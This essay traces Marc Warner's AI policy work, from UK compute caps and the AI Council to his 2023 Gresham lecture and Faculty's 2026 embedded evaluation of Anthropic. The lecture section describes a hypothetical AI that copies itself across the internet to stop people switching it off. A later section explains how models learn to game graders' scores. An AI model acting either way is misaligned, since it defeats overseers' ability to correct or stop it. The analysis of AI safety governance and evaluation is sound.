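The weakness of such a cap is that compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce with current methods. A cap of 10²⁵ would prevent it. If researchers then find algorithms that need a quarter of the compute, the same ability takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the permitted amount, and the cap no longer prevents it.

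Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, and the European Commission can amend the EU threshold. But governments would need to know how quickly algorithms were improving, and a lower limit would also restrict developers of harmless models. The formula also leaves out compute used after training, which may improve a model's answers by letting it work on them for longer. A limit on "complexity", Warner's other suggestion, would have a similar problem if it meant the number of parameters, because better training can make a small model more capable than an older large one. The audits he asked for would have to cover what a compute limit missed.

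### The last meeting

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, with Warner, Smith and Camrose present. Smith thanked members for their work on the government's early approach to AI. Blake Bower, a director in her department, then set out plans for a more flexible arrangement in which experts would advise on particular issues as needed. Members wanted the new arrangement to offer "critical challenge", look ahead to new technologies and include people with different backgrounds and opinions, according to the AI Council minutes.

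AI safety research had its own item on the agenda, nearly four years after the Council left safety out of its first themes. Members recommended work across disciplines, better public understanding and frameworks that covered both risks and opportunities. They also thought Britain should try to influence AI technologies before they reached the market. In a separate discussion they raised risks to democratic processes and risks from the government's use of AI. The minutes do not mention compute limits or a ban, although the meeting took place less than three weeks after Warner's interview.

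On 7 July the UK government announced that members' terms were ending and said the terms of reference allowed a fixed period of up to three years. This explanation is incomplete, because Warner, Hall, Lawrence and several others had joined in 2019 and had already served three years by the middle of 2022. The terms of reference also allowed a second term, so these members had presumably begun one or had their first extended, but the closure notice gives no dates for either.

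Ministers could have appointed new members when those terms ended instead of closing the Council. They had already said in the March white paper that they would review its role. Paul Scully, a technology minister, gave a further reason in October, when he told Parliament that a wider group of advisers would "expand the diversity of input on policy issues", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). None of these explanations refers to Warner's interview, which he gave after ministers had announced the review.

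### What replaced the Council

The wider group took over the job of advising. The UK government said it would invite former Council members to join as individual experts for the whole technology department, so they might be consulted on subjects other than AI. Under the plan Bower described, ministers could still ask Warner for his opinion, but there would be no standing committee on AI to agree a joint report like the Roadmap.

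The Foundation Model Taskforce took on research into AI safety. Three days before the Council's last meeting, the government had named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, as chair of the Taskforce. He would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to Smith. The government modelled the Taskforce on the one that had obtained Covid-19 vaccines, gave it authority to make decisions quickly, and asked it to do safety research before an international summit in Britain later that year.

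The Taskforce had advantages that the Council had lacked, including £100 million in funding. AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. That brought it closer to the proving ground that Warner and his colleagues had proposed in April, although the companies had no legal duty to provide access. Its rules on interests were also more specific than the Council's. Hogarth agreed, among other measures, to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

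In October an MP asked Scully whether the Taskforce included any former members of the Council. He replied that they had all been invited to join the wider group of advisers, which would be separate from the Taskforce, and did not say whether any had joined the Taskforce itself. By then the Taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth gave evidence as its chair, alongside Lawrence, to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

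## From the case for human-led AI to evaluating frontier models, November 2023 to 2026

The safety summit that the Taskforce had been preparing for took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Faculty appears on the government's list of participants, but the list names organisations rather than people, so it does not show whether Warner attended. He made his fullest public argument about AI on 27 November in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, 2023), a lecture at Gresham College in London. He aimed to explain the debate so that people outside the field could join it, because he thought that building powerful AI would mean writing human values into software.

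### The coffee robot

Warner began with an imaginary robot. He asks it to fetch a coffee as quickly as possible, and it smashes through the office door. He adds a rule about the door, and the next day it treads on the cat. When he adds a rule about the cat, it snatches a drink from another customer. After he forbids theft, it walks into a burning kitchen and comes back charred. When he tells it that the coffee is not so important if something physical is in the way, it notices that it is raining and returns with nothing.

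A longer list of prohibitions could apparently prevent the early failures, but the robot that gives up in the rain already has the whole list and still cannot weigh one consideration against another. People do this from context and can hardly explain how. The technical problem is to write an objective function, the quantity a system tries to maximise, that includes everything a person would take for granted. Warner compared it to King Midas's wish and called it an unsolved scientific problem.

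He quoted the heads of two AI companies to show that people building the technology were worried too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", although his short-term concern was accidental misuse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. OpenAI was already Faculty's commercial partner, and Anthropic would later pay Faculty's parent company to evaluate its models.

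### Superintelligence and the off switch

Warner measured intelligence by capability, which is how well a system achieves its goals, and generality, which is the range of settings in which it can do so. A chess computer is very capable and very narrow, since it beats everyone at chess but cannot tell a cat from a dog. He rated himself as very general and fairly capable, and ChatGPT as somewhat less general. A superintelligence would be at least as general as a person and much more capable.

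He told the audience that nobody could yet say whether such a system was possible, but that he knew of no scientific reason against it. He pointed out that the compute used by leading algorithms had grown a millionfold in ten years, which is a doubling about every six months. He said the newest models might be close to the processing a human brain does in its first 18 years, though he warned that the brain estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. He also argued that people have often overrated their place in nature, for example by putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. That is a reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but it does not show that more compute will get a machine past it.

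Faculty's *Human-led AI* (2024), a digest of the lecture that the company published in January, goes further on this point and treats the claim that superintelligence is impossible as the one that would need extraordinary evidence. The lecture transcript has no such passage, so the wording should count as Faculty's, not Warner's.

Warner used a hypothetical example to explain why people might not be able to switch off a dangerous AI system. He imagined a very powerful system with the goal of reducing carbon in the atmosphere. People whose livelihoods depend on emissions would have a reason to stop it, so to succeed it would have to prevent them, perhaps by copying itself onto every computer on the internet. It would not need malice or a survival instinct to do this, because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

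He mentioned one possible remedy, which is to keep the machine permanently uncertain about what people want, so that it asks before acting. A small example shows why this could work. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 20:

- acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average;
- doing nothing is worth 0;
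- asking, and acting only if the owner agrees, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The advantage of asking over acting is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. It falls to zero when the machine is certain that the plan is good, so a machine that is certain but wrong has no reason to accept correction. The example also assumes that the owner judges correctly and that asking has no drawbacks. Warner claimed only that designers would have to build in an off switch deliberately, a modest and well-supported conclusion.

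### Green zone, red zone

On the chart of capability and generality Warner marked a large green region of AI that people have used for decades and completely understand and control. In the red region they have neither understanding nor control. He wanted Britain to move as fast as was reasonably possible in the green zone, for the sake of healthcare, security, renewable energy and an economy that he said had "essentially flatlined" since 2008. (That overstates a real slowdown.)

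He was much less sure about the red zone, and asked whether anyone should enter it at all. Powerful AI might help with disease or climate change, if a shortage of intelligence is holding humanity back. But companies and individuals want wealth, fame and power, so they have an incentive to race.

He thought the argument depended on two unknowns: how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it will be to make it care about people, known as the alignment problem. In 2023, short estimates for its arrival were two to five years, and long ones were a few decades. Each unknown has two rough answers, giving four possible worlds.

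Pessimists think superintelligence is close and alignment is hard. They favour strong regulation, a halt to most research and a single international centre to end the race. Warner objected that this would leave the technology in the hands of a few, limit its uses and tempt countries to run secret programmes. Optimists think superintelligence is distant and alignment is easy, so they want to encourage research and deploy AI widely. Warner said that if they are wrong, they could give everyone superweapons.

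He described no policies for the other two worlds. A government that thought alignment was hard but superintelligence was decades away might pay for safety research now and leave strict limits for later. If superintelligence were close and easy to align, the main problem might be who controlled it. Warner proposed working out policies for each quadrant and choosing a portfolio that would do tolerably well in all of them. He promised a version of this sensible method by the end of the lecture. But he only restated the two camps' positions in the closing section, and he told anyone who felt certain that they had "more clarity than I do".

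### Doubts about regulation

Warner doubted that governments could effectively regulate something experts did not understand, since governments struggled even with housing and energy. He then considered lessons for AI from other fields, usually adding a warning.

| Field | Lesson for AI | Drawback Warner gave |
|---|---|---|
| Creative industries | Protect long-term work, as copyright does | Companies have extended copyright, perhaps at the cost of wider creativity |
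| Nuclear power | Demonstrate safety before building | Critics say the rules held back safer nuclear plants, so more people die from coal pollution |
| Cybersecurity | Pay outsiders to attack the system and find its weaknesses | None |
| Medicines | Test before release, as in clinical trials | Critics say the bureaucracy keeps drugs from patients, some of whom die |
| Finance | Know who the customers are, and at first give powerful systems only to trusted ones | Heavy burdens on banks without a matching fall in fraud |
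| Aviation | Investigate accidents truthfully and learn from them | None |

The lecture is softer than the BBC interview of six months earlier, in which Warner wanted audits and strong limits on compute for AGI and said a ban might follow. At Gresham he mentioned compute only to compare machines with brains, and he presented a halt to research as the pessimists' policy, not his own. He also did not return to his deadline of six months to a year for decisions on AGI, although the first six months were just ending.

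He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a public lecture should present both camps fairly; the transcript supports either reading. The two positions are compatible, because strict rules can be necessary even if governments are likely to write bad ones. His doubts are weakest against the compute limit he had suggested, because officials could apply it without understanding the model.

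### The three tenets of human-led AI

Warner preferred two routes to what developers were doing in 2023, which was mostly to build powerful algorithms that they neither controlled nor understood well. One was to assemble more general systems from safe, understandable components and increase their power gradually. The other was to enter the red zone directly, with mathematical guarantees of safety. He listed several technical programmes that he considered fundamentally safer, including work by Stuart Russell and by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Faculty's own human-led AI. The last has three tenets:

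- it is safe, meaning that every algorithm has a governance mechanism that controls its actions;
- it is modular, so that people can test and understand each component separately;
- it is human-centric, with explanations built into its structure and algorithms.

Faculty was already using the approach to help NHS hospitals manage the flow of patients, and commercial clients used it for supply chains and for keeping machines running. These tasks have measurable outcomes and a person in charge. Warner gave no results comparing human-led systems with others. The tenets are design principles rather than tests, because he did not say how good an explanation has to be or who decides whether a governance mechanism works.

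The lecture groups human-led AI with Russell's and Bengio's programmes, as if it addressed the same problem. Faculty was more careful in its digest, which places human-led AI in the green zone of reliable, narrow models and leaves the red zone to the other programmes. By the company's own account, then, human-led AI is a way of building ordinary software well and does not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

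### Does the argument still hold?

Three years later, the green zone is much harder to find on Warner's chart. He defined it by understanding and control but drew it on axes of capability and generality, which matched his definition well enough when most working AI was narrow. Businesses now use general models for everyday work. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its general-purpose model, to help Accenture's clients move to full-scale use. Companies routinely use such models without completely understanding them, so the models are still not green by Warner's definition.

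His test of understanding and control therefore remains useful, but his advice to move quickly in one zone and carefully in the other gives little guidance when the same model drafts a memo and writes software on its own. Modularity has a similar problem, because engineers can put checks around a large model and test each one, but the model itself is a single very large component that they cannot yet take apart and understand piece by piece.

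The coffee robot example only partly applies to current language models. Asked how to fetch a coffee, a model can now give a plan that spares the cat. Part of the problem has moved from the instruction to the training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the score becomes an objective function with gaps of its own. This is a new form of Warner's worry, because a model can learn to pursue a high score instead of serving people as intended.

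### Government testing, and the sale to Accenture

After Bletchley, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported a significant change in the government's approach in February 2025, when the body became the AI Security Institute and Britain separately signed a deal with Anthropic on public services. Faculty worked with the institute on baseline safety assessments of general-purpose models, according to Accenture's January 2026 announcement, reposted by AI Spectrum India. Faculty also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the safety of their models.

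Parliament had given that body no statutory powers over developers. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The data law passed in June 2025 did not include such rules. Britain had neither the compulsory audits nor the compute limits that Warner had asked for in 2023, and testing still depended on agreements with the companies.

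On 6 January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the purchase as part of the consultancy's attempt to recast itself as a leader in AI. Accenture completed the deal on 16 March without disclosing the price (Accenture, 2026). More than 400 Faculty staff joined Accenture, a company of about 784,000 people. Accenture also acquired Frontier, Faculty's software for business decisions. Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its Global Management Committee while remaining chief executive of Faculty.

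His statements about the sale were commercial. In January he said that Faculty's vision had always been a world in which "safe AI delivers widespread benefits to humanity", as UKTN (2026) reported, and that clients now rightly wanted to reinvent their businesses. In March he called the next few years "hugely consequential for the world" and said that companies not already built around AI would find it hard to adapt and would need partners like Accenture to do so. He did not mention regulation or superintelligence there, but acquisition press releases rarely discuss extinction, so the omission is poor evidence that he had stopped worrying about it.

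### Working inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 18 September Anthropic chose Accenture as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead the work, which covers red-teaming models (trying to make them fail or cause harm), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

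An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's. Its staff can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to the people making those decisions. Anthropic expects evaluators to check that it keeps its safety commitments, find its blind spots and report incidents. A tester who receives only a finished model can do little of this. But these functions don't include the power to stop a training run or a release, so Anthropic's managers would still decide what to do about a bad result.

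Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called the sums commitments, a stronger term than Anthropic's "expect to invest". Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

Warner runs the business that leads the partnership, and the work resembles two of the lessons in his lecture: outside red-teaming and testing before release. These facts don't show that he proposed the agreement or negotiated its terms, and the two companies made the promises in it.

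### Can a paid partner be independent?

The obvious objection is that Anthropic is paying its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, added that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The two companies also run a joint business group that sells services built around Claude. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture more than its evaluation fees, because it might alarm clients Accenture had recommended the model to.

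Anthropic conceded part of this in its announcement, saying it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government but would pay directly because neither source existed. It also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would improve the evaluations, and that embedded evaluators would make Anthropic's accountability easier to verify without reducing that accountability. The second argument depends on what the evaluators may publish, and Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards and face restrictions on what else they may sell to the same client.

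Two of Warner's own comparisons suggest different answers about whether evaluators should be paid directly. Businesses hire red teams to find their weaknesses, and nobody minds that the client pays, because the client wants to know. Air accident investigators also have to tell the public what went wrong, even when the airline would rather they did not. Embedded evaluators are supposed to do both jobs, and direct payment is a much bigger problem for informing the public than for finding weaknesses.

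On 15 October 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It still listed Accenture as an evaluator. Whether Accenture meets these criteria could depend on whether one considers the whole company or only Faculty. Accenture is far too large to depend on one such contract, but $200 million a year would be a great deal of money for Faculty, which has about 400 people.

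Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that it was working with another evaluator, SecureBio. Using several evaluators gives some protection against the weakness of any one of them. METR is funded by donations, including money from the AI Security Institute, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

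Donations do not remove the company's control over what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Accenture would need the same right before outsiders could judge its reports on Anthropic.
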